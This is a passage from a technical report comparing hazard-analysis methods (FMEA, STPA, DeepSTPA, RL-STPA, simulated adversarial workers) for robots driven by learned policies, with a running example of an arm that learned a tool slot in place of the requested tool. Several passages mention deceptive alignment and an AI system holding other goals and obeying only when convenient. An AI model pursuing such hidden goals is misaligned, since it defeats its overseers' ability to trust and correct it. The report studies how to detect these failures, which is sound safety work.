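Several of their entries come close to describing the fault in the example cell. Under data collection, they list incomplete data and recommend sampling a wide variety of scenarios, including rare ones. Under validation, they warn that an unrepresentative test set can give a false sense of reliability. An integrator following these entries might ask whether 400 demonstrations on one rack were varied enough. However, an integrator could easily take "insufficient data" to mean that more demonstrations are needed, even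 if they all use the same layout.

The template's columns for severity, occurrence and detection are the same as in an ordinary process FMEA. A follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), introduces criteria tailored to machine learning for all three ratings, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. It also adds one step for defining the problem and analysing hazards at system level, and another for constructing the correct answers or reward signals used in training. Its examples come from autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. These criteria should help different teams rate the same evidence in the same way, but for the example cell, someone would still have to collect that evidence on rearranged racks.

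Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, name shortcut learning as a model failure. The closest entry in their summary table is brittleness, with reliance on surface cues as one of its causes. The sign of brittleness is a large change in results when someone rewords the input or a software tool fails. This test would probably miss the slot-1 policy. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 did almost as well on reworded instructions as on the original ones and failed mostly when objects changed places.

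Pan and colleagues give causes, signs and controls for each failure in the table, but no ratings. They are also cautious about turning incident reports into rates, because the reports rarely record how often the system was in use. For the example cell, the number of wrong deliveries would mean little without the number of requests made while the tools were out of place.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes an FMEA for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. The example shows that an FMEA can record a wrong goal as a failure. However, "low but non-zero" could mean anything from one delivery in a million to one in fifty, so an integrator could not use it to decide whether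 the knife may stay on the rack.

### The four questions applied to FMEA

A team can state the hazard in a functional FMEA if it words the function in terms of what the worker asked for. The effects column is an advantage because it records what happens to the worker as well as what the arm did.

FMEA is less dependable for finding the hazard. The handbook's seven types of failure hint at it much more weakly than the HAZOP guide word "other than" does. The lists for machine learning rightly direct attention to the training data, but none includes an explicit instruction to write down what stayed the same in every demonstration, although a team could easily add one.

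The method handles likelihood badly because it requires a rating but provides no way to estimate one for a layout that nobody has tested. Leaving the rating blank would be more honest, but a team under pressure to finish the form will probably enter a low one because tests with the original rack showed no failures. The wrong-tool failure will then drop down the list of priorities.

FMEA can lead to actions that someone can verify. The handbook requires the team to assign responsibility for each action, set a deadline and confirm that the action was effective. If the team replaces the knife with one whose blade retracts, it can check the new tool and lower the severity rating. Retraining the policy instead would justify a lower occurrence rating only for the rack arrangements the team has tested.

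## System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first decides which outcomes are unacceptable, then looks for commands that could lead to them, and then for what could cause those commands. This is the opposite direction to FMEA. A command can be dangerous even when every component works, so STPA seems well suited to problems like a robot arm smoothly delivering the wrong tool.

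The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA from STAMP, a theory of accidents that treats safety as a problem of control. In STAMP, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has failed. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook, the usual guide to STPA, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though every part had worked as designed.

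### Losses and hazards

The analyst begins by identifying losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the example cell, these could be injury to a person (L-1), damage to equipment (L-2) and lost production (L-3).

A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Under ISO 12100, the knife edge is itself a hazard. In STPA it isn't, because Leveson and Thomas reserve the word for states that the system should never enter. An aircraft in flight can crash, but nobody would build one that had to stay on the ground. Similarly, a cell that supplies knives will have a blade in it. Its hazards could be:

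- H-1: The cell puts a blade within reach of a person who does not expect one. [L-1]
- H-2: The cell strikes or presses a person harder than the body can tolerate. [L-1]
- H-3: The cell lets go of a tool that nobody is holding. [L-1, L-2]

None of these hazards mentions a component. "The policy goes to the wrong slot" would be a cause, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. H-1 mentions what the worker expects, so the system has to include the worker. The handbook allows this because it draws the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over, and an integrator can influence a worker's expectations.

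The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 becomes "the cell must not put a blade within reach of a person who does not expect one". If the cell violates this constraint, a second one requires it to detect the violation and keep the person from grasping the blade. Neither constraint specifies a sheath, a tray or a tool detector, because choosing a solution now could rule out a better one.

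### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram that shows each controller, the process it controls, the commands (called control actions) it sends, and the feedback it receives. A controller has a process model, which is its internal picture of the state of things, and a control algorithm, which uses that picture to choose control actions. People can be controllers too, and their process model is usually called a mental model.

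In the example cell, the worker controls the policy by asking for a tool or pressing the stop button, and watches what the arm does. The policy controls the arm and the gripper, and receives camera images and sensor readings. The analyst gives each controller its responsibilities, then works out what it has to know to fulfil them and where that information comes from. For the policy, the result might look like this:

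| Responsibility | What the policy has to know | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the tool that the worker requested | The request, and which tool is in which slot | The worker's words and the camera |
| Offer the tool to the worker's free hand | Where the hand is, and whether it is free | The camera |
| Let go once the worker has hold of the tool | Whether the worker is pulling on it | A force sensor in the wrist |

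Drawing the control structure can expose flaws before the analysis itself begins. Here, the policy is the only automated controller with any information about which tool is in the gripper, so a bad choice goes unchecked until the worker looks at the tool.

An arrow in the diagram means only that one party can send a command to another. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not mean the recipient will obey. The worker's request for the driver is a control action that the policy may or may not carry out.

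### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The analyst checks each command in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe. The table does this for the handover, in which the policy holds out the tool and lets go of it.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The policy does not let go when the worker has hold of the tool and the arm is about to withdraw. | H-2 |
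| Given | The policy gives the handover while the tool held is not the tool requested. | H-1 |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The policy gives the handover before the worker is ready. | H-1, H-3 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The policy stops supporting the tool before the worker has a firm hold. | H-3 |

Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to be the true state of the system, regardless of what the controller believes. "The policy gives the handover while it mistakes the knife for the driver" would break this rule because it includes a perception error, which is a possible cause. STPA leaves causes to the next step, whereas the HAZOP team in the previous section could go directly from "the arm brings a different tool" to proposing better lighting.

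The analyst also has to list the command even if a safeguard, such as an alert worker, might prevent the injury. STPA is a worst-case method, and integrators don't want the policy to hand over the wrong tool even if no one is hurt.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. That completeness covers the ways a command can be wrong, but the analyst has to supply the contexts, which are unlimited in number. The wrong tool is a fairly easy context to identify because the responsibilities already mention the requested tool. Negating the second responsibility is just as useful, since it gives "the policy gives the handover at a point where the worker has no free hand", which could lead an analyst to consider the seated worker's face.

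### One complete loss scenario

The last step is to explain how the hazard could come about. Some explanations leave the command itself blameless. For example, the policy may choose the right slot while a slipping joint sensor puts the gripper one slot off. The others explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, and the handbook sorts these into four groups:

| Cause | Possible explanation for the wrong-tool handover |
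|---|---|
| Failure of a physical controller | The policy's computer develops a fault and repeats an earlier command. |
| Unsafe input from another controller | A scheduling program replaces the worker's request with one for the knife. |
| Inadequate process model | Glare makes the knife look like the driver. |
| Inadequate control algorithm | The camera shows the knife clearly and the policy takes it anyway. |

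The prompts for the process model are detailed. The feedback may be wrong, late or missing from the design, or the controller may receive correct feedback but misread or ignore it. The control algorithm has only three prompts. The implementation may be faulty, the specified algorithm may itself be flawed, or it may become inadequate as things change.

A list of causes is not yet a scenario. According to Leveson and Thomas, the commonest mistake at this stage is to write down single factors such as "sensor failure" and miss the way several of them combine. A complete scenario for the example cell could read:

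> Somebody cleans the rack and puts the knife in slot 1 and the driver in slot 3. A worker asks for the driver. The camera shows both tools clearly. The policy gives the handover while the tool held is not the tool requested, because the driver was in slot 1 in all 400 demonstrations and training never favoured looking for the driver over going to slot 1. Nothing else in the cell compares the tool with the request. The worker is looking at the workpiece, expects a handle, and closes a hand on the blade. [H-1, L-1]

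Based on this scenario, the integrator could require that a component other than the policy confirm the tool before the arm comes within the worker's reach, that no tool on the rack have an exposed blade, or that the approval tests include every tool in every slot. The scenario is much more useful than the label "policy error" because each of its sentences describes a step at which someone could prevent the accident.

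But it is easy to write for anyone who already knows about the slot-1 policy, and analysts who don't know about it may write something different.

### Amazon's warehouse robots

Gianpiero Negri, who heads a robot safety group at Amazon Robotics, presented an STPA of a mobile warehouse robot at a workshop at MIT in March 2026. The robot carries stock between storage and picking stations at up to 2 m/s, day and night, in aisles it shares with people. A neural network combines laser scanner and depth camera readings to detect what is around the robot.

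*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) lists three losses, three hazards and nine unsafe control actions. Six of these actions belong to the motion controller, including giving no stop command when a person is within braking distance and resuming motion while somebody is still 0.8 metres away. One belongs to the path planner and two to the perception system.

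Nine selected scenarios explain how these could happen. Four of them concern what the robot can see:

- Another robot passes and blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, just as a person steps into the blind spot.
- People wear yellow vests, which do not match the training data, and the network confidently misclassifies them.
- The scanner's signal slowly degrades and no alarm goes off.
- The colour of the lighting changes, and over three months the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7%.

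Two more involve delay. In one, 50 robots work in a space designed for 20, and the system's reaction time grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. In the other, 15 people and eight robots are present at once, and the total delay becomes too long even though each component is within its specification. The remaining three involve an emergency stop command lost to radio interference, a moved stack of pallets that disrupts the robot's estimate of its position, and a motion sensor that drifts over four hours.

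Negri derives eight requirements from these, each with a pass mark. For example, in at least 95% of cases the robot has to give the stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person. It also has to slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds when its input looks unfamiliar or a sensor degrades. A proposed supervisor, placed between the human operator and the robot's navigation, would help to meet the requirements. According to the slides, the new design satisfies all eight, but the analysis and simulations were still under way in March, and Amazon had yet to schedule a 30-day pilot with ten robots and a six-month trial with 120.

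The study is good evidence that STPA helps engineers identify accidents in which no component fails. In the yellow-vest example, an engineer who inspected the robot afterwards would find every part working. Negri also argues that FMEA could hardly have captured the two perception entries, but the slides include no FMEA of the same robot for comparison.

None of the nine scenarios describes a robot that perceives its surroundings correctly but pursues the wrong objective. The vest scenario has the closest origin, a gap in the training data, but there the robot fails by not recognising a person. In an unsafe control action that more closely resembles a wrong objective, the robot does not slow down within two metres of a person because it has no rule linking speed to distance. Such a robot could see the person and still not slow down. However, Negri describes the missing rule as a gap in the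 process model and traces the unsafe control action to the two scenarios about delay.

This might be due more to the robot than to STPA. The slides mention machine learning only in the perception system, and the motion controller uses conventional methods, so the robot may have no learned goal that could be wrong. The nine scenarios are also only a selection. A fairer test would apply STPA to an arm whose network both recognises objects and chooses the task.

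### Where a wrong objective would go

In STPA, the process model is the obvious place for a false belief about the world, but it is less clear where to put a false objective.

The control algorithm arguably covers the policy's objective. The algorithm turns the controller's picture of the world into commands, so whatever the policy is pursuing has to show up there. Leveson and Thomas also describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, and they state in their introduction for non-engineers that a controller must have at least one goal. The slot-1 policy after the swap also fits their description of an algorithm that "becomes inadequate over time due to changes."

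A thought experiment supports this reading. If the policy would bring the driver when given perfect information about the rack, the fault was in its process model, but if it would still bring the knife, the fault is in how it chooses. The simulated mouse is a case of the second kind, because it ran to the corner of the maze even though a separate input channel gave the cheese's position.

The first two prompts for the control algorithm refer to a *specified* algorithm, and the third follows from them, which makes all three hard to apply to a learned policy. An analyst studying an aircraft's braking software can compare the program with its specification and judge whether the specification is adequate. Nobody specified how the policy in the example cell should choose a tool, so the analyst has nothing to compare it with.

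The handbook also takes the controller's goal as given. Its example is a thermostat that keeps a room within a range someone has set. The list of causes does not prompt the analyst to consider that a controller might have a goal other than its assigned one. A longer list in an appendix adds errors about operating modes, other controllers and the person in charge, as well as safety requirements that nobody communicated or verified properly, but it has no entry for a mistaken goal either. Even for human operators, Stefanakos and colleagues describe the usual prompts as feedback, the operator's mental model, and external information such as procedures.

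An analyst may be drawn to attribute the accident to the process model, because "receives correct feedback but ignores it" seems to describe an arm that takes the knife in plain view of the camera. Following the handbook, the analyst would then ask why the process model was wrong. That question leads back along the feedback path to the sensors, and the analyst will probably recommend a better camera.

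STPA can account for a wrong objective, but only if the analyst already thinks to look for one. This is a real gap in a method meant to prompt analysts, though it would be easy to close. For each responsibility of a learned controller, the analyst could ask which other objective would have produced the same behaviour throughout training, and in what layout that objective would produce a different command. This addition would be consistent with Leveson and Thomas's warning that their own list of causes is almost surely incomplete and should not serve as a checklist.

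Studies of general-purpose AI systems support the same conclusion. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) relies on an earlier threat model for the possibility that an AI agent has bad aims, and lists conflicting goals as a cause only for the human organisation around the agent.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, supply hazard-analysis prompts specific to AI. One of their scenarios is an AI system with "a different set of goals" from those its designer intended, which complies with commands only when they suit those goals. They class this as a failure of the controller's process model, because the controller, here the human in charge, wrongly assumes that the system shares the intended goals. They leave cases where the AI is the controller for later work, and say that their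 framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the intended goals.

Their classification is correct but incomplete. The worker in the example cell does falsely believe that the arm brings what people ask for. But an analyst who considers only that belief will try to correct it, perhaps with a warning sign, and the policy will keep fetching from slot 1. Whoever trained and approved the policy holds a more important false belief, and a control structure that begins when the cell goes into service leaves that person out.

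### Putting the training into the diagram

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, three of them on collaborative robots, that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two of the 31 modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Leaving out development may do little harm with ordinary software, but a learned component can fail because of its data or training, and an analyst who looks only at operation will not see that cause.

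Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds the stages of making the learned component to the control structure, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment, and breaks the network down into its layers. The remaining steps stay the same. The first addition builds on the handbook, where Leveson and Thomas show a control structure for a regulated industry with development on one side and operations on the other. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for reinforcement learning, reinterprets the steps to suit a trained network.

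Qi and colleagues applied DeepSTPA to an automatic emergency brake for cars, trained by reinforcement learning. Their diagram treats the developer as a controller and reward design as a control action. One unsafe control action is "incomplete reward function design", in which the developer forgets a secondary goal and the trained brake then gives wrong commands. This entry does place the fault in the objective itself, but the fault is a wrongly written reward, which a careful colleague might notice by reading it. The example cell has no reward to read, and none of its demonstrations is faulty on its own.

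The same idea still works if the demonstrations take the place of the reward. The trainer becomes a controller, the policy becomes the controlled process, providing demonstrations is the control action, and test results are the feedback. The analyst can then go through the four types as before:

| Type | Unsafe control action by the trainer |
|---|---|
| Not given | The trainer provides no demonstrations with the driver outside slot 1, although people can rearrange the rack. |
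| Given | The trainer provides demonstrations with right-handed workers only, although left-handed people will use the cell. |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The trainer records the demonstrations before anyone has decided how the rack may be arranged. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The trainer stops recording while all the demonstrations still come from one layout. |

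Of the three methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis comes closest to making the analyst check what stayed constant in the 400 demonstrations. To complete an entry, the analyst has to name a context in which these demonstrations would be the wrong ones, which requires comparing the conditions of recording with the conditions of use.

The trainer's process model includes the belief that the policy fetches the requested tool. The feedback supporting this belief comes from a series of test deliveries on the original rack, which the policy passes. The results are accurate, but they would be the same if the policy had learned to go to slot 1. In the handbook's terms, the necessary feedback does not exist. The analysis therefore represents the policy's wrong objective as a wrong belief in the trainer's process model, a kind of cause that STPA's prompts are good at uncovering.

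It also leads to a requirement that, before approving the policy, the trainer must have results from racks where the named tool is not in its usual slot. An inspector can check the test record for these results. Meeting the training requirement need not take more demonstrations, since Chen and colleagues got much better results by spreading the same number over more layouts.

A team using DeepSTPA might not get this far. For another fault in the braking network, Qi and colleagues list inadequate generalisation as a possible cause and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training data) as a remedy. In the example cell, a trainer could follow that advice by changing the colours and brightness of the images, but the driver would still be in slot 1 in every image.

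Breaking the network down into layers is less promising for this hazard. One entry for the brake is a filter so large that the network extracts too little detail from its input. Such an entry makes sense for a perception problem, but for this hazard an analyst would need to know which layers make the arm prefer a slot to a tool, and few integrators could find out. The breakdown also stretches the notion of a command rather far.

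Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but also slower and more difficult. These ratings are their own judgements, with no count of the hazards each method found. An integrator with limited time would probably do best to add the trainer, the demonstrations and the tests to the diagram and leave out the layers.

### Stating, finding, estimating and controlling the hazard

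Analysts can state the hazard better with STPA than with the other two methods. The statement "The policy gives the handover while the tool held is not the tool requested" identifies the command and the context, and its link to H-1 identifies the harm. STPA doesn't require a part to have broken, so it avoids the argument over what counts as a failure in FMEA. It also distinguishes a wrong delivery of the knife from a correct one, which contact limits cannot do.

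STPA's four types of unsafe control action and its list of responsibilities lead the analyst quite directly to the wrong-tool handover, but not to the reason for it unless the analyst adds a prompt about objectives or includes the training in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. That is encouraging, but they are promoting their own method and give no sign that any of the comparisons involved a learned objective.

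Results also depend on the analyst. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to AI coding agents inside a company. They expect that other analysts using the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which make an analyst's judgements open to inspection but do not remove them. Gao and colleagues add that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model of the system. If the trainer is missing from the diagram, the analyst will not examine the demonstrations.

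STPA deliberately does not estimate likelihood. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can know the probability of a hazard early in a design, or even later if the system relies heavily on software. They have seen project teams dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there was a plausible way for them to happen. Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their findings, because numbers without operational data would imply false precision.

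STPA cannot replace the risk estimation that the integrator must do under ISO 12100. But the loss scenario can show the integrator where to measure, because in it the wrong delivery results from a rearranged rack.

How much STPA helps with control depends largely on which of its outputs the integrator uses. Inverting the unsafe control action gives the requirement "the policy must not hand over a tool that the worker did not request". This requirement is correct, but no inspector could verify it for every rack and every worker. The requirements from the complete scenario are easier to verify. For example, an inspector can put the knife in slot 1, ask for the driver, and see whether a separate check stops the arm.

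## Tests that can reveal a wrong goal before deployment

Putting the knife in slot 1 and asking for the driver is a useful test because the two goals the policy may have learned require different movements. Trials on the original rack cannot show which goal it learned, however many the arm passes.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the integrator of the example cell runs 300 trials on the original rack, with a right-handed worker on the east side, and the arm brings the right tool every time. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, known as the rule of three. For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%.

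The limit applies only to the conditions in which the trials took place, so it does not cover the swapped rack.

A few trials on the swapped rack would reveal much more about the policy's goal. Each result multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by how much more likely that result is under the first. On the original rack, a policy that looks for the driver and one that goes to slot 1 are equally likely to succeed, so the odds don't change. On the swapped rack, suppose a policy that looks for the driver takes the knife, now in slot 1, by mistake in 5% of trials, while one that goes to slot 1 takes it in 95%. If the arm takes the knife once, the odds in favour of the slot-1 goal rise 19-fold. If it does so three times in a row, they rise nearly 7,000-fold.

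The integrator could instead take the 300 trials from ordinary working days, so that the 1% limit also covers rearranged racks. But if the tools are out of place for only one request in 200, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 trials includes a rearranged rack.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, showed that ordinary success rates can be misleading. They tested π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and two world-action models (robot policies that also learn to predict video). On LIBERO's Object tasks, all four succeeded in at least 98% of attempts with the usual instructions. The team then asked for a different object in the same scene, always one that was visible and within reach. The arm went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, and for the requested one in at most 13%. On real arms, π0.5 went for the old object in 81% of trials and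 GR00T-N1.7 in 94%.

However, this test would miss the slot-1 policy. Each of those scenes went with one task in training, so a policy could work out the task from the scene and ignore the name. In the example cell, every request comes with the same rack, so the policy has to use the name, but it may have linked each name to a slot. Such a policy would pass if the integrator asked for each of the four tools in turn on the original rack. To catch it, the integrator has to change the rack and repeat a request.

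### Trials that separate the rival goals

To design such trials, the integrator lists the goals that fit the demonstrations and looks for arrangements in which those goals lead to different movements. The table lists these goals and arrangements for requests for the driver, assuming the original driver has a yellow handle.

| Arrangement | Intended goal | Rival goals |
|---|---|---|
| The driver and the knife trade places. | Takes the driver from slot 3 | "Slot 1": takes the knife |
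| Slot 1 is empty, the driver is in slot 3 and the knife is off the rack. | Takes the driver from slot 3 | "Slot 1": closes on air; "leftmost tool": takes the tool in slot 2 |
| The knife is in slot 1, a red-handled driver in slot 3 and a yellow-handled hex key in slot 4. | Takes the driver from slot 3 | "Slot 1": takes the knife; "yellow handle": takes the hex key |
| A right-handed worker stands on the west side. | Offers the tool on the west side | "Fixed point": offers it on the east side |
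| A worker on the east side is holding a part in the right hand. | Offers the tool to the left hand | "Right hand": offers it to the full hand |
| The driver and the knife trade places, and the worker is seated and left-handed. | Offers the driver to the left hand, at seated height | Any combination of the above |

The tester should record which tool the arm takes and where the arm offers it, as well as whether the trial succeeded. Blunt copies of the tools and a jointed dummy can keep people out of danger, but the copies need to look like the real tools on camera.

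Ten trials of each arrangement, 60 in all, would be enough to show which goal the policy usually follows, but too few to establish a low failure rate. Ten trials without a failure on the swapped rack would only put an upper bound of about 26% on the policy's failure rate there, and a 1% bound would take 300 such trials.

A more thorough test is still practical. Four tools fit into four slots in 24 orders, and with two hands, two sides of the bench and two postures there are 192 combinations. Trying each one once would take fewer trials than the 300 on the original rack and would reveal much more. An integrator with less time can put every tool in every slot using four orders. Choosing those orders so that no tool has the same right-hand neighbour twice also helps to expose a policy that has learned "the tool to the left of the knife".

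### Testing by perturbation

*RL-STPA* adapts STPA to reinforcement learning and makes experiments part of the hazard analysis. In conventional robots, engineers can analyse perception, planning and motor control separately. One trained network may do all three, so analysts using RL-STPA instead divide the mission into phases and test the network on each. They identify the phases from the timeline of successful missions, groups of situations that produce similar activity inside the network, and expert knowledge. Training still covers the whole mission because the policy may learn strategies that span several phases.

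For each phase, the analysts write down unsafe control actions of the usual four types. They then search for conditions that cause them by running the policy through a grid of perturbations:

- Sensors: random noise, a view that is up to half blocked, and delays of up to five frames.
- Actuators: random noise and a lag of up to five time steps.
- Environment: wind of up to 40 mph, fog and moving obstacles.

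The analysts use the results to limit where the policy may operate and to change its training. They then test the retrained policy and repeat the cycle until they consider the remaining scenarios acceptable.

The worked example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Its mission has three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, where the drone must fly past a tree to reach a target on the other side. It succeeded in all its flights without wind and with wind of 2.25 m/s. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it was 90%. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 m.

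The analysts concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training. This seems generous, since one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed. All 20 flights in the windless test succeeded, but with so few flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

They traced most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too strong or too weak. In response, they added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles and training stages with increasing wind. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%, according to a set of slides from the same project, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025).

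RL-STPA can find and reduce capability failures. Its listed perturbations are much less likely to expose a proxy goal, because almost all of them leave the correct destination unchanged. Noise, delay and fog make the target harder to reach, and wind or a moving obstacle may require a different path. In the obstacle test, the target is always on the opposite side of the tree from the start, so "fly to the target" and "fly to the far side of the tree" require the same flight in any wind. Moving the target to one side would make the two goals require different flights.

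A perturbation test could even favour the wrong policy. If something blocks the camera's view of the driver on the original rack, a policy that looks for the driver may stop, while the slot-1 policy carries on and succeeds. Jiang and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the instructions for the Object tasks with unrelated sentences. π0.5 still completed the original task in 65% of attempts, and one of the world-action models did so in 87%. A tester who counted these as successes would rate the policies as robust, although nobody had requested the task they completed.

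RL-STPA could easily add a fourth category of perturbation for counterfactual changes, such as moving the target. Its division of the task into phases would help the analyst choose these changes. For the example cell, the analyst could take choosing, grasping, carrying and offering the tool in turn, and ask what the arm was aiming for in each phase and what always coincided with that aim.

### Virtual workers that look for danger

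A program can also search for dangerous situations. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put a simulated worker into a model of a robot cell and rewarded the worker for provoking dangerous collisions. The worker could combine six ways of walking with six postures. At each step, the program checked whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, including around a fence.

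Monte Carlo tree search chose the worker's actions. It builds a tree of possible action sequences, exploring new branches and returning more often to those that have led to more danger. A state counted as unsafe if the worker was touching the robot while the robot was moving fast enough to exceed the ISO/TS 15066 force limit for the body part in contact.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated cells, each built with a deliberate flaw by people who had not helped to develop the method. In one, a pressure mat stopped the robot when someone stepped on it, but the worker could walk round the mat and reach in behind the fence. In another, a scanner slowed the robot enough to protect the worker's arms and body but not the head. In a third, the speed limit did not allow for the weight of a heavy workpiece. The search missed the flaw in one of 60 runs, compared with seven for random actions.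 In the run that missed, the search converged on a milder collision and stopped searching for a worse one.

The same researchers also studied mistakes in the order of work in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021). The simulated worker carried parts between two stations in six steps, with four possible actions at each step, giving 4,096 sequences. Only 266 remained after impossible ones were removed, such as putting down a part before picking it up. The program first simulated the sequences closest to the normal routine, then varied the walking speed and the position of the part in the riskiest ones to make them more dangerous. With 500 simulations, it found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 27 for a random search. With 300, it found no more than the random search, but the hazards it found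 involved fewer worker mistakes.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023), a virtual worker learned by trial and error to collide with a mobile robot that delivers parts in a factory. The better of two versions caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, but hardly any more kinds of collision. In the other version, the reward added up the risk at every moment, and the worker learned to exploit this by repeatedly stepping in front of the robot, triggering its emergency stop, and moving away until it restarted. Rewarding only the riskiest moment of each attempt solved the problem.

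Huck, Ledermann and Kröger expected their approach to suit neural networks, because the search does not require information about how the robot works inside. But the approach would need several changes for the example cell.

First, the search has to treat more than hard collisions as unsafe. Gently handing someone the knife when they asked for the driver should also count. This is easier to check in simulation than in the workshop, because the simulator's state already includes which tool is in the gripper.

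The virtual worker also has to be able to change the conditions that were constant in training, by putting tools back in the wrong slots, sitting down, changing sides and reaching with the other hand. The second study already treats doing one action in place of another as a basic human error, and returning a tool to the wrong slot would fit that category.

All three studies assume that the robot reacts in the same way whenever the worker does the same thing. This is reasonable for a programmed robot, but a policy such as π0.5 generates each movement starting from random noise, so its reaction can vary. If an arrangement makes the policy fail one time in ten, testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

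Measuring risk by distance and speed guides the search gradually towards a collision, but the choice of tool is either right or wrong, so it gives no such guidance. The program could instead reward the worker as the gripper gets closer to the wrong tool. It would also have to exclude cases in which the worker grabs the knife from the rack, because these would earn the reward easily and reveal nothing about the policy.

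### How well simulators predict real failures

A learned policy chooses its movements from camera images, so searching for its mistakes in a simulator is useful only if it makes the same mistakes in the workshop. Physics simulators calculate movement and contact from models of the objects, then draw the scene. Video simulators are generative models that take a starting image and the robot's commands and produce the images that should follow.

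Researchers usually check a simulator by comparing success rates in simulation with those on real robots. They report Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 if the paired rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three physics simulators using five vision-language-action models and nine tabletop tasks. The figures for video simulators come from the studies that introduced those simulators, including the work on Gemini Robotics and Veo, *PlayWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *RoboWorld* (2026).

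| Simulator | Type | Comparison | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | Physics | Five policies, average over three kinds of change | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | Physics | Five policies, average over four kinds of change | 0.73 |
| REALM | Physics | Five policies, average over four kinds of change | 0.79 |
| Veo | Video | One policy, across different kinds of change | 0.86 |
| PlayWorld | Video | Policies with widely varying success rates | 0.88 |
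| HF-WM (from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*) | Video | Six policies | 0.98 |
| RoboWorld | Video | Eight policies | 0.99 |

The studies used different policies and tasks, so the table cannot show which simulator is best. The averages also combine very different results. For changes of layout, which matter most in the example cell, REALM and VLA-Arena both had correlations of about 0.86, while SIMPLER's was 0.42. For changes of wording, SIMPLER's correlation was only 0.09. Even the high correlations are uncertain, because with five policies an observed correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.99.

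A high correlation means a simulator ranks policies well, but the integrator of the example cell has one policy and needs to know how often it will fail. Simulated success rates were lower than real ones in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* and slightly higher in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026). A simulated failure rate therefore needs checking against real trials before it goes into a risk assessment.

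HF-WM's figure of 0.98 is also less relevant here than it looks. The simulator received each policy's recorded actions and predicted their results, but in a test for a wrong goal, the policy has to look at a rearranged rack and choose its actions itself.

Video simulators are particularly weak at depicting failures because their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe models that show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. They altered recorded movements in 160 test cases and had people inspect the resulting videos. Four existing simulators showed an implausible interaction in between 7.5% and 54% of their videos. Extra training with feedback on such defects reduced the rate for the team's own model from 48% to 6%. However, 3% of its videos still had faulty objects, such as one that vanished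 or appeared twice. Such errors are a problem for a test that depends on which tool is in which slot.

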